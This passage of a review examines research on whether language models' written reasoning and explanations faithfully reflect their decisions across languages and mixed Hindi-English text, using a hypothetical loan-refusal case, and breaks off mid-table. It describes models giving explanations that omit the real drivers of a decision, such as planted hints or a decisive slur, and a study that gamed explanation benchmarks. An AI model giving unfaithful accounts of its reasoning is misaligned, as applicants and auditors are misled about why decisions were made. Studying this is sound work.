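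Language models make subtler mistakes when they mix languages. Winata's raters objected to "In which año did", which puts a Spanish noun in the middle of an English question, and to "recreational 수학", which splits the fixed phrase "recreational mathematics" between English and Korean. A model may score poorly on such text partly because the text is odd, so real customers might fare better. They might also fare worse, because synthetic text is usually tidier than what people write. *LipiMix* (2026), a project on Nepali in Latin letters, collected 92,762 spellings of 15,651 words, or about six per word, from online comments and other sources of variation. GPT-5.2's transliterations probably vary much less.

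Spelling and script also make it hard to measure how mixed a text is. One common measure, the Code-Mixing Index, is

(*N* − *m* + *P*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of words, *m* is the number in the most frequent language and *P* is the number of places where the language changes. The banking message has nine words, six of them Hindi, and four changes, so its score is (9 − 6 + 4) / 9, or 0.78. But a program has to label each word first. If it goes by script, it will label all nine words English and return 0. If the customer had typed everything except "UPI" in Devanagari, the same program would find one English word and two changes, and return 0.33. Li and colleagues could separate English from Chinese by its characters, but that shortcut fails for Hindi in Latin letters.

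Better software looks at the words themselves, but *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, reports that the most common kind of natural switching is the insertion of a single word, which is too short for reliable language identification. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) excludes mixed text and romanised Hindi from its evaluation, partly because no single language label fits a mixed sentence. A lender that chooses the language of its notices automatically can't exclude customers who write this way. If its software identifies language by script, everyone who writes Hindi in Latin letters will get a notice in English.

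### Testing explanations of decisions on mixed text

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's written explanation of a decision on mixed-language text is faithful. The closest is *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, by Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), who trained small classifiers to detect abusive posts in English and Hinglish. They used various methods to highlight the words that seemed to drive each decision, then deleted those words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell.

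Deleting the words highlighted by integrated gradients lowered the classifiers' confidence by up to 0.82 in Hinglish and 0.74 in English, so highlights can be at least as faithful on mixed text. But the Hinglish drop was only 0.41 when the method had to highlight a fixed number of words. LIME's Hinglish highlights best matched those of human annotators but were less faithful than those of another method that matched poorly. Deleting LIME's words lowered confidence by only 0.41 to 0.45, compared with up to 0.68 for the other method. The English and Hinglish posts came from different datasets and went to different classifiers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mixing languages. It also tested highlighted words, whereas a refused applicant would read an explanation in sentences.

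A direct test could work as follows:

1. Bilingual volunteers receive the same sheet of financial facts and write a loan application in English, in Hindi and in their usual mixture, with their own spelling. Other speakers check that the facts match. The researchers add a copy of the Hindi version in Latin letters, to separate the effect of script from that of mixing.
2. A model lists the figures it has read, decides, and explains its decision. It does this many times for each version, because some decisions change by chance.
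3. Where the figures are right, the researchers alter the fact that the explanation cites, for instance by lowering the debt payments, and check whether the decision changes. They then alter a fact that the explanation leaves out.
4. They compare decisions across the versions. If the model read the same figures but refused the mixture more often, and its explanations never mention the language, then the language is an unverbalized factor.

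Without the Hindi version, a general weakness in Hindi would look like an effect of mixing. The test would also need to be fairly large. If explanations were faithful for 80% of English applications and 75% of mixed ones, the researchers would need roughly 1,100 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they compared versions by the same writer. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of 376,000 annotated items of real Hinglish in both scripts, could help them check that the volunteers' mixtures resemble what people normally write.

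## Whether written reasoning drives the answer in every language

A lender that bases a refusal notice on a model's reasoning trace assumes that the decision depended on the trace. The English-language experiments that McMillan and colleagues summarised cast doubt on this assumption. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it in other languages.

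They used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made six of them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The other two came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The number in a name like R1-Qwen-32B is the model's size, in this case 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice general knowledge questions in 15 languages and 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. The questions were the same in every language.

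### Getting a model to reason in the applicant's language

Zhao and colleagues first told each model, in the language of the question, to think in that language. Many models still reasoned in English. On Yoruba questions, no model wrote more than a fifth of its sentences in Yoruba. The researchers then forced the language by writing the first words of the trace themselves, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German", and letting the model continue. The table gives some of the results on general knowledge.

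| Model and language | Sentences in that language, told → forced | Correct answers, told → forced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Qwen-14B, Yoruba | 9% → 75% | 31% → 23% |
| Qwen3-14B, Yoruba | 7% → 91% | 42% → 20% |
| R1-Llama-70B, Yoruba | 9% → 94% | 40% → 36% |
| R1-Llama-70B, Hindi | 4% → 73% | 65% → 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, Hindi | 0% → 67% | 58% → 73% |

All eight models lost accuracy when they had to reason in Yoruba, and six did no better than random guessing, which would score 25%. In Hindi, two models improved and the other six lost accuracy.

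Task difficulty also matters. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same forcing method on questions in 11 languages. On competition maths, forcing raised the share of R1-Qwen-32B's traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On school maths, the model already used the requested language 94% of the time, and forcing raised accuracy from 70% to 72%. A simple comparison, such as whether 46% exceeds 43%, is closer to school maths, so a lender that needs only this from a model might lose little accuracy by requiring a trace in the applicant's language. A lender that lets the model weigh the whole application has less reason to expect so small a loss.

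Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in Thai or Telugu almost every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but it gave fewer correct answers, and using 250 examples didn't reliably help. More recent attempts have had better results. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a small model trained to reason in Japanese that remained competitive with English-reasoning models on most tests but fell short on several tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the original models never reasoned in Greek when given Greek questions, while the retrained versions used the intended language about 98% of the time. An early retrained version produced a non-English trace for all 1,000 questions even when the researchers told it to reason in English.

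Without such training, an applicant may receive an answer in one language based on reasoning in another. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mostly answered in the language of the question but did 91% to 99% of its reasoning in English on one test.

That suits staff who read only English, but not the applicant. A lender might therefore let the model refuse a Yoruba speaker based on an English trace, then have it reason through the application again in Yoruba and send her the second trace. But that trace would come from a separate run, which might rest on different reasons or even reach a different decision. Translating the original trace also has risks, but the translation at least starts from the reasoning that accompanied the refusal.

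### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues next gave a model a question in one language with a reasoning trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked it to answer immediately. If the answer depends on the trace, worse traces should produce worse answers.

R1-Qwen-14B's written reasoning drove its answers to the school maths problems. When the problems were in Chinese, the model solved 88% with its own Chinese reasoning traces but only 40% with its Telugu traces. When they were in Telugu, it solved 28% with its Telugu traces and 87% with the Chinese ones. The 87% almost matches its accuracy in Chinese, as one would expect if the model mostly copied the number at the end of the trace.

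The researchers also measured whether the model solved the same problems before and after a swap. Let *A* be the set of problems that it solves with its own traces and *B* the set that it solves with the substituted ones. Then

consistency = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of problems it solves both times divided by the number it solves at least once. Suppose there are ten problems, and the model solves numbers 1 to 8 with its Chinese traces and numbers 1, 2, 3 and 9 with its Telugu traces. It solves three problems both times and nine at least once, so the consistency is 3/9, or 0.33. Putting Chinese traces into Telugu prompts would give a different score, because both sets would change.

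Consistency was higher between related languages, such as English and German, than between distant ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons more similarly in related languages. But consistency also depends heavily on accuracy, so a low score may only mean that one set of traces contains more mistakes. If a model solves 88% of the problems with one set of traces and 40% with the other, consistency cannot exceed 0.40/0.88, or about 0.45, however similar the traces are.

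The model's answers depended on language as well as on the content of the trace. When the researchers put Swahili traces into English prompts, the model solved 33% of the problems, compared with 26% when both the prompt and the trace were in Swahili. It also usually did better when they first translated the Swahili or Telugu traces into English. The reasoning was the same, apart from any changes Google Translate introduced, but the model used it better in English. A lender's model could therefore give two applicants different decisions even if their traces contain the same reasons.

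### Removing part of the trace, or changing a number

To find out which part of a reasoning trace matters, the researchers divided it into thirds, removed one of them and asked the model for the answer. Removing the last third lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy on school maths by 27% of its original value in English, 43% in Swahili and 16% in Chinese, but raised it in Telugu.

In the other test, the researchers left the trace complete but changed a number in its last sentence, so a trace that ended with 18 might now end with 23. They then counted how often the model gave the altered number as its answer.

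| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46% | 69% | 28% | 22% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 63% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. R1-Qwen-32B supports this, since it repeated the wrong number five times as often in Swahili as in English, but several other models do not. R1-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Llama-8B repeated it less often in Swahili than in English, R1-Llama-70B hardly ever repeated it in Chinese, and the Qwen3 models rarely did in any language, except the larger one in Telugu. Even R1-Qwen-32B lost a smaller share of its accuracy in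 Chinese, Thai, Bengali and French than in English when its traces were truncated. A lender cannot assume from these figures that its own model relies on its traces more, or less, in any particular language.

### What a copied error means

Suppose the trace for Meena's loan contains the line "2,300 / 5,000 = 46%" and an auditor changes the result to 41%, within the lender's 43% limit. A model that now approves the loan is following the trace without checking it. A model that still refuses may not have used the trace, or it may have redone the division and detected the error. If it redid the division, the ratio matters to its decision at least as much as it does for the model that copied the mistake, and an explanation citing the ratio would be just as faithful.

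Copying a wrong number can therefore be a sign of weak ability. R1-Qwen-32B solved 96% of the school maths problems in English but only 49% in Swahili, so it was less able to spot a wrong number in Swahili. Many of its Swahili traces would have led to a wrong answer before the researchers changed anything. But weak ability can't be the whole explanation, because in Chinese the same model solved 87% of the problems and still copied the wrong number 59% of the time.

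The Qwen3 models raise the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models seldom copied the error because they had seen the problems in training and remembered the answers. But removing the last third of the trace cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy in English from 95% to 20%, and a model that remembered the answers should not have needed that part. Perhaps the model used the correct number from elsewhere in the last third instead of the altered one. If so, its answer still depended on the trace, though not on the one sentence the researchers had changed.

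A follow-up tried to measure how often models reach an answer before writing it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut traces off at ten or twenty evenly spaced points and asked for the answer each time. At each point they multiplied the model's accuracy by the share of its correct answers that had not yet appeared in the visible text:

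score = accuracy × (1 − share already written).

If a model is right 60% of the time halfway through its trace, and the answer is already visible in a quarter of those cases, its score at that point is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Averaged over the whole trace, R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.53 on school maths in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition maths, it scored 0.06 in English and close to zero in the other two languages. The model could often solve easy problems without its full trace, especially in English, but seldom hard ones.

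Memory could account for some of this. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem to make the old answer wrong, but models that had to answer without a reasoning trace still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. The old answer was still correct in roughly a tenth of the altered problems, so 30% is an upper limit on memorisation. The same models usually answered reworded problems correctly, which suggests they had not simply memorised the original text.

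Comparing a debt ratio with a limit is easy, so a model might well decide to refuse before writing anything. In that case the trace would not have produced the decision, but it could still be faithful. If the model would have approved Meena at 42%, "46% exceeds 43%" is the real reason, whether the model worked it out before or while writing. An auditor can check this by changing the payments in the application, which is a more direct test than changing the trace.

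Liu and colleagues found that Nemotron-32B, a model trained by trial and error to reason, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept reasoning. If a lender's model did this, a summary of the whole trace could include reasons that the model wrote only after reaching its decision.

### Questions of knowledge and questions of reasoning

The kind of question may matter more than the language. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model relies more on its reasoning trace when it cannot recall the answer. In English, it may recall which religion a festival belongs to without any reasoning. In Yoruba, where it has learned less, it may have to follow whatever the trace contains. Mathematical problems require calculation in every language, so reliance on the trace should differ less between languages for those problems.

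They tested four small models in eight languages on multiple-choice questions about medicine, religion and general facts, and on maths and logic. A second model replaced one word of each trace with its opposite. If *z* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer and *z*′ the probability after the change, the effect is

log *z* − log *z*′.

A fall from 98% to 49% gives 0.69, and no change gives 0.

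On knowledge questions, the effect was larger in languages with less available text. The altered word moved the probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Maths and logic questions showed no such trend overall. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

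The 35% figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because even a fall from 99% to 98% counted. On the questions about religion, where the trend was steepest, the altered word changed 2% of the answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba. The models also produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones, and the usable Yoruba questions may be unusual. When Resck and colleagues kept only the cases with enough data or the cleanest edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

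Checking an applicant against a fixed debt limit requires calculation, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a model's reliance on its trace to vary much with the applicant's language. It might vary if the lender also asked the model whether the applicant's employer was likely to survive the year. In English, the model could already have an opinion of the company and write a trace that didn't affect that opinion.

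None of these tests shows that a trace is complete. When Gemma rejected Li Wei's application because of the credit score, the grammatical errors may have led it to write a harsher trace, which then determined the decision. That trace would pass every test in this group, because removing or altering it would have changed the decision, but Li Wei would still not learn about the grammar. Resck and colleagues make the same distinction and cite an experiment by Onyame and colleagues, who planted misleading hints in prompts in several languages and found that nearly all the traces left them out.

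### Comparing the text with the model's internal state

Another way to test a trace is to compare it with what the model has represented internally. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) does this with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 variants that other researchers had made unsolvable by removing or contradicting a fact. One variant gives a town 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". A model translated all the problems from English into French and Greek, and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found 95% to 97% of a sample of the translations accurate.

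Six models attempted each problem twice. One prompt told them to solve it, while the other also allowed them to declare it unsolvable. Another model then classified each response by whether it treated the problem as solvable. Its classifications matched a human's on 93 of 100 responses.

To read the internal state, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the numbers inside a model. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers took these lists from a layer around the middle of the model, at 20 points in each response. If *h* is one such list, the probe calculates

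*P*(solvable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)),

where *w* gives a weight to each number in the list and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives high values for problems that are solvable and low values for those that are not. The researchers call the result the model's "Solvability Belief". They count a response as faithful if the probe's prediction matches the judge's verdict.

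| Model | English | French | Greek | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 72.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 73.0% | 72.3% | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 61.5% | 62.6% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 52.9% | 49.8% | Yes, in favour of English |
| French-Alpaca-8B | 47.3% | 49.8% | – | No |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 50.0% | – | 51.0% | No |

The last two models are versions of Llama that other developers adapted to French and Greek. Five of the six models agreed with the probe slightly more often outside English, but the gaps were under four percentage points. Only one of these gaps was significant, and the other significant result was in the opposite direction. On this evidence, the title's claim that more capable models are less faithful is too strong, especially since the larger Qwen3 model was within two or three points of the smaller one.

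The researchers tested the gaps with a two-proportion *z*-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of responses, and *p* the overall rate. For Qwen3-4B, with 2,830 responses in English and 5,660 in French and Greek together, *z* is about 3.6, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The test treats every response as independent, but the 1,102 unsolvable problems are variants of far fewer originals, and a model may respond similarly to variants of the same problem. That could make the gap look more certain than it is. The three languages also share the same problems, so a test for matched pairs could have detected smaller gaps.

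The larger difficulty is that the researchers trained the probe on whether each problem was really solvable, because they had no record of what the model "believed". If a model wrongly treats an impossible problem as solvable, both internally and in writing, a good probe may still find traces of the contradiction and predict "unsolvable". The response would then count as unfaithful, although it accurately reflected the model's mistake. With a perfect probe, the agreement rate would measure accuracy rather than faithfulness, because it would equal the share of problems that the model classified correctly.

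The figures for the Qwen3 models fit this interpretation. When told only to solve the problems, both models recognised more of the impossible ones in Greek than in English and wrongly rejected fewer of the solvable ones. That alone would raise their agreement with a reasonably accurate probe. The probe was also less accurate in Greek than in English, significantly so for four of the five models tested in both languages, so the comparison relies on a weaker measure in Greek.

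The prompt made far more difference than the language. On the impossible problems, Gemma 4's agreement rate rose from 27% to 76% in English and from 29% to 79% in Greek when the prompt allowed it to declare a problem unsolvable. A model told to solve a problem and give a final answer may produce one even if its internal state indicates that something is wrong. The practical lesson for lenders is to let the model report that an application is unclear, in any language, instead of forcing it to approve or refuse.

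A similar probe could probably detect whether Meena's message mixes Hindi and English, since any model that processes the message will represent its language somehow. But this would not show that the mixture affected the decision. To test that, the auditor would have to use activation patching and see whether changing the values that represent the language turned the refusal into an approval.

### Newer and larger models

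The models in these experiments are small or old compared with the best commercial systems of late 2026, which may behave differently. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for South-East Asian languages, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already almost as accurate on school maths when it reasoned in the language of the question as when it reasoned in English. This held for both low-resource and high-resource languages. The open-weight models were still clearly more accurate when they reasoned in English, and the gap was wider for languages with fewer resources. The loss of accuracy that Qi and colleagues measured may therefore be shrinking in the best commercial systems, at least for easy maths.

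A model that answers correctly in two languages may give different reasons in each. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models the same questions in seven languages, including Hindi, and compared the visible traces between languages only where both answers were correct. They scored each pair of traces from 0 to 1 by matching the steps in one with the most similar steps in the other. Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the test, and the models as a group ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. A cruder comparison of the whole texts gave 0.77 to 0.86, so an auditor who used only that method would overestimate the agreement.

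Some of the divergence would occur even within one language, because a model rarely explains anything the same way twice. To account for this, Sun and colleagues reworded the English questions and compared the resulting English traces with each other. These matched each other more closely than English traces matched those in other languages, so changing the language had an effect beyond that of rewording. The method may still count differences in wording or layout as differences in content. The traces matched least at the step that states the answer, even though both answers were correct.

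If a lender's model behaved like this, it could refuse both Meena and an English-speaking applicant with identical finances, citing debts to one and a short employment history to the other. Both reasons might be true, since a refusal can have several causes, but each applicant would try to fix a different problem. Sun and colleagues make no claim about whether the traces reflect the models' internal workings, so their results cannot show which applicant, if either, was given the reason that drove the decision.

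No published study appears to have repeated the wrong-number test across languages on the strongest commercial models, and outsiders would struggle to do so because the test requires control over the trace. None of these experiments involved a refusal, either. A maths problem has one right answer and a short route to it, so it is easy to see when a model has followed a false step. But a lender's model may have to weigh income, debts and an uncertain job, and an auditor who alters one sentence of that trace may have no way to know what the decision should then be.

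## English explanations of decisions on non-English text

A lender whose staff read only English may have its model explain decisions in English, whatever language the applicant used. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether this affects the evidence a model quotes for its decisions. For each text, they changed only the language of the explanation. With English explanations, removing the quoted evidence changed the decision less often, which suggests the decision depended on it less. The effect appeared in all 24 comparisons, but it could also have come from the way the researchers removed the evidence.

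### The same text, explained in two languages

The experiment had three conditions.

| Language of the text | Language of the explanation | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | A point of reference |
| Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali | The same language | A system that works in the user's language throughout |
| Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali | English | A system whose staff read only English |

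Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did three tasks. In the first, from e-SNLI, they decided whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, from FEVER, they checked a claim against a passage. In the third, from HateXplain, they decided whether a social media post was hate speech, merely offensive or neither. All three datasets are in English, so the researchers produced the non-English versions with a translation model, NLLB-200.

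For each text, the models gave a decision, copied one to three short passages as evidence and wrote a brief explanation. They copied the evidence in the original language even when they explained in English. The prompt specified the language of the explanation from the start, so this instruction could affect which passages the models chose. Putting the explanation before the evidence made little difference, changing comprehensiveness, the main score, by no more than 0.008.

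### Three scores for the evidence

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision on text *x*, *E* the evidence it quotes and *N* the number of texts. Comprehensiveness measures how often the decision changes when the researchers mask the evidence, replacing its words with a placeholder:

comprehensiveness = (number of texts where *f*(*x* without *E*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

Sufficiency measures how often the decision stays the same when they mask everything else:

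sufficiency = (number of texts where *f*(*E* alone) = *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

Span agreement compares *M*, the set of words the model quoted, with *H*, the set of words that count as human evidence:

span agreement = 2 × |*M* ∩ *H*| / (|*M*| + |*H*|).

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined the first two measures by how far the model's confidence falls. The newer versions count only changes of decision. If a model is choosing between two answers, a drop in confidence from 98% to 51% does not count, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts in full.

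One Hindi example has the sentence "barish ho rahi thi, isliye usne chhata liya aur ghar se nikli", meaning that a woman picked up an umbrella on her way out because of rain. Qwen had to decide whether this supports a second sentence, "usne barish ki wajah se chhata istemal kiya", which gives the rain as her reason for using an umbrella. Both times, Qwen decided that the first sentence supports the second.

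| | Hindi explanation | English explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted evidence | "barish ho rahi thi" (it was raining) and "chhata liya" (took an umbrella) | "barish ho rahi thi" |
| Decision after masking the evidence | Changes to "neutral" | Stays the same |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Span agreement | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If the human evidence was the whole 12-word first sentence, the calculation gives exactly the two agreement scores. With the Hindi explanation, Qwen quoted six of those words, and 2 × 6 / (6 + 12) is 0.67. With the English explanation, it quoted four, and 2 × 4 / (4 + 12) is 0.50. Measuring sufficiency would mean keeping only the quoted words and checking whether Qwen still made the same decision.

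### What changed when the explanation was in English

The table gives the results for Hindi texts, with the score for Hindi explanations first and the score for English explanations second.

| Task and model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama | 0.678 → 0.604 | 0.271 → 0.334 | 0.545 → 0.509 |
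| Fact-checking, Qwen | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Fact-checking, Llama | 0.247 → 0.199 | 0.621 → 0.674 | 0.147 → 0.162 |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 0.616 → 0.567 | 0.312 → 0.361 | 0.354 → 0.290 |
| Hate speech, Llama | 0.820 → 0.804 | 0.159 → 0.178 | 0.221 → 0.261 |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 comparisons across the three tasks, four languages and two models, and 19 of the falls were statistically significant. Most of the other five falls were in Bengali. Accuracy changed by less than 0.01 in each comparison, so the models did not seem to understand the texts any worse when they explained in English.

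The largest fall was in Hindi fact-checking with Qwen. Masking the evidence changed 58% of its decisions when it explained in Hindi, but only 10% when it explained in English. This fall was much larger than usual. Llama's score on the same task fell by only 0.048, and the median fall across all comparisons was about 0.09. The direction, at least, seems robust to the prompt's wording. When the sentence-pair task was repeated with five versions of the prompt, the gap for Qwen in Hindi was about eight times the usual variation between versions.

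Sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons, and span agreement rose in 16. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that asking for English explanations makes a model choose passages that justify its decision well but that it did not need to make the decision. They call this a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness.

The evidence for greater plausibility is indirect, because span agreement measures which Hindi words the model quoted, not whether anyone found its English explanation convincing. Bilingual raters scored some of the explanations, and their scores tended to be higher where span agreement was higher (a correlation of 0.67). But the researchers report only this correlation, not whether the raters found English explanations more convincing than those in the original language.

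Higher agreement with human evidence (plausibility) also does not imply greater faithfulness. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared ways of highlighting important words in several languages and found that the most plausible methods were not the most faithful.

### Why hate speech was different

Comprehensiveness also fell in the hate-speech task, but span agreement rose in only four of the eight comparisons, compared with twelve of sixteen in the other two tasks. The researchers think English explanations lose slang and cultural cues. In their example, a Chinese post uses a slur for a group, calls its members trash and demands they leave the city. When Llama explained its decision in Chinese, it quoted the slur and the insult, and masking them changed its verdict from hate speech to offensive. When it explained in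 English, it quoted the insult and the demand but left out the slur, and masking that longer passage did not change the verdict.

The slur does seem to have been decisive, and a moderator who read only the English explanation would not have known about it. If the platform had suspended the author's account, the author might have received a notice citing the wrong words as the reason.

It is less clear that cultural cues explain the whole pattern, because the posts were machine-translated from English. According to the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), machine translation often distorts meaning and tone, and researchers who translated posts between languages found inaccuracies in dialect, slang and sarcasm. Translation may therefore have removed some cues before the models read the posts. The models also quoted their evidence in the language of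 the posts they read, so a slur could appear in it without first being translated into English.

The difference between tasks may also come from how the researchers obtained the human evidence. For hate speech, people had highlighted words in the English posts, and the researchers transferred the highlights to the translations by word position. For sentence pairs, the original dataset also has highlights, but the researchers instead used its written explanations and counted words that appeared in both the translated explanation and the text. In one Hindi example, "isliye" ("therefore") counts because it happens to appear in both, while "liya" ("took") is excluded because the explanation uses another form of the verb. A rise in agreement measured this way is hard to compare with one measured from highlights.

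### The "deceptive" example

The researchers use the umbrella sentence as an example of a pattern they call "deceptive", in which span agreement rises while comprehensiveness falls. But span agreement fell in this example, from 0.67 to 0.50, so by their definitions it belongs with the cases in which both scores fall.

They also suggest that "took an umbrella", which Qwen left out of its English version, probably caused the decision. No one masked that phrase alone, so the example cannot show whether it did. The second sentence mentions both the rain and the umbrella, and either may have been enough for Qwen to reach its decision. If so, Qwen would change its decision only when both phrases were masked, and an explanation that quoted just the rain would be incomplete but not false. In another of their examples, with nearly the same sentence, Qwen quotes both phrases whichever language it explains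 in.

The same problem can arise with loans. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that if either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty, improving only one leaves the penalty in place. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debts are too high or whose job is too recent, and an applicant fails on both counts. A notice that cites only the debts gives a real reason, but its comprehensiveness would be 0 because the lender would still have refused the applicant over the recent job.

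The researchers estimate that the deceptive pattern accounts for 41% of Qwen's sentence-pair cases. This figure can't apply to the whole test, because the same breakdown shows comprehensiveness falling in 63% of cases and rising in 19%. That would lower the average by 44 percentage points, but the average fell by 14. For hate speech, the breakdown implies a fall of 56 points, but the actual fall was 10. The percentages may come from a selection of problem cases, in which case they are weak evidence of how often an English explanation would mislead someone.

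### Did the models simply quote less?

Masking six words usually affects a prediction more than masking four, so a model that quotes less tends to get a lower comprehensiveness score. Banerjee and colleagues did not control or report the length of the evidence, though earlier studies had addressed this problem. DeYoung and colleagues warned that high comprehensiveness scores are sensitive to length, and when they scored methods that rank words by importance, they removed fixed shares of the text, from 1% to 50%. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, removed the same number of words for every method.

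The length of the quoted text could by itself explain the umbrella example, but probably not the overall result. When a model quotes less, less text remains after the researchers mask everything else, so sufficiency should normally fall along with comprehensiveness, but it rose every time. In the hate-speech example, Llama quoted more text in the English condition, and comprehensiveness still fell.

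### Two scores that move like mirror images

A more serious problem is that comprehensiveness and sufficiency moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. Each of the two models has 27 pairs of scores across all conditions, including the English texts, and the two scores add up to between 0.84 and 1.00 in 49 of the 54 pairs.

Their definitions don't require this. Ideal evidence would score 1 on both, for a total of 2. A total near 1 means that the model's decision stayed the same about as often with only the evidence as with everything except the evidence. The table shows how often Qwen's decisions on Hindi texts stayed the same under each kind of masking.

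| Task and masked text | Hindi explanation | English explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, evidence masked | 28% | 54% |
| Sentence pairs, everything else masked | 25% | 39% |
| Fact-checking, evidence masked | 42% | 90% |
| Fact-checking, everything else masked | 33% | 61% |

In all 24 comparisons, the decision was more likely to stay the same with English explanations, whichever part of the text the researchers masked. This may be because, as the researchers say, the models chose neat passages they didn't need. But the results would look the same if the models quoted equally good evidence in both conditions and the request for English made them less sensitive to masked text. For instance, a small model might fall back on the same answer more often when it is told to write in English and the text is full of placeholders.

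The results for English texts give some support to this alternative. Banerjee and colleagues treat English explanations of English texts as roughly the best to expect, yet comprehensiveness was higher for native-language explanations of translated texts in 18 of 24 cases. In fact-checking, Qwen's comprehensiveness was 0.271 in English and 0.931 in Chinese. Qwen's explanations may be far more faithful in Chinese, but it seems at least as likely that placeholders disrupt its reading of Chinese more than its reading of English.

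A model's behaviour on masked text can change these scores on its own. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) made a model respond differently when it detected masked text. On one set of medical texts, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's measured performance.

A further test, masking each condition's evidence under the same prompt, could help separate the two possibilities. If the evidence from the English condition still scored lower at equal length, that would mean the model had chosen worse passages. If the difference disappeared, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

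### Comparing the evidence with random words

Another safeguard is to check whether the evidence matters more than the same number of random words. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison in 2019. On English sentence pairs, random words scored 0.081 for comprehensiveness and the best highlighting method scored 0.437, using the confidence-based version of the measure. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made the comparison separately for each text and argue that the result also depends on how the researcher removes the other words.

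They tested seven language models, mostly by keeping the 20% of words that a method highlights as most important. If *s* is the model's confidence in its original decision, the share of the signal that survives is

(*s*(kept words) − *s*(empty text)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text)).

They then kept 50 random sets of words, each as large as the highlighted set. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the highlighted words beat, and random words would achieve 50%.

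The remaining words were either deleted, which leaves an unnatural fragment, or replaced with words from other texts (retrieval infill), which keeps the length the same but can introduce misleading signals. In the paper's example, a model's confidence that a review is positive is 78% for the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 50% for an empty text.

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- |
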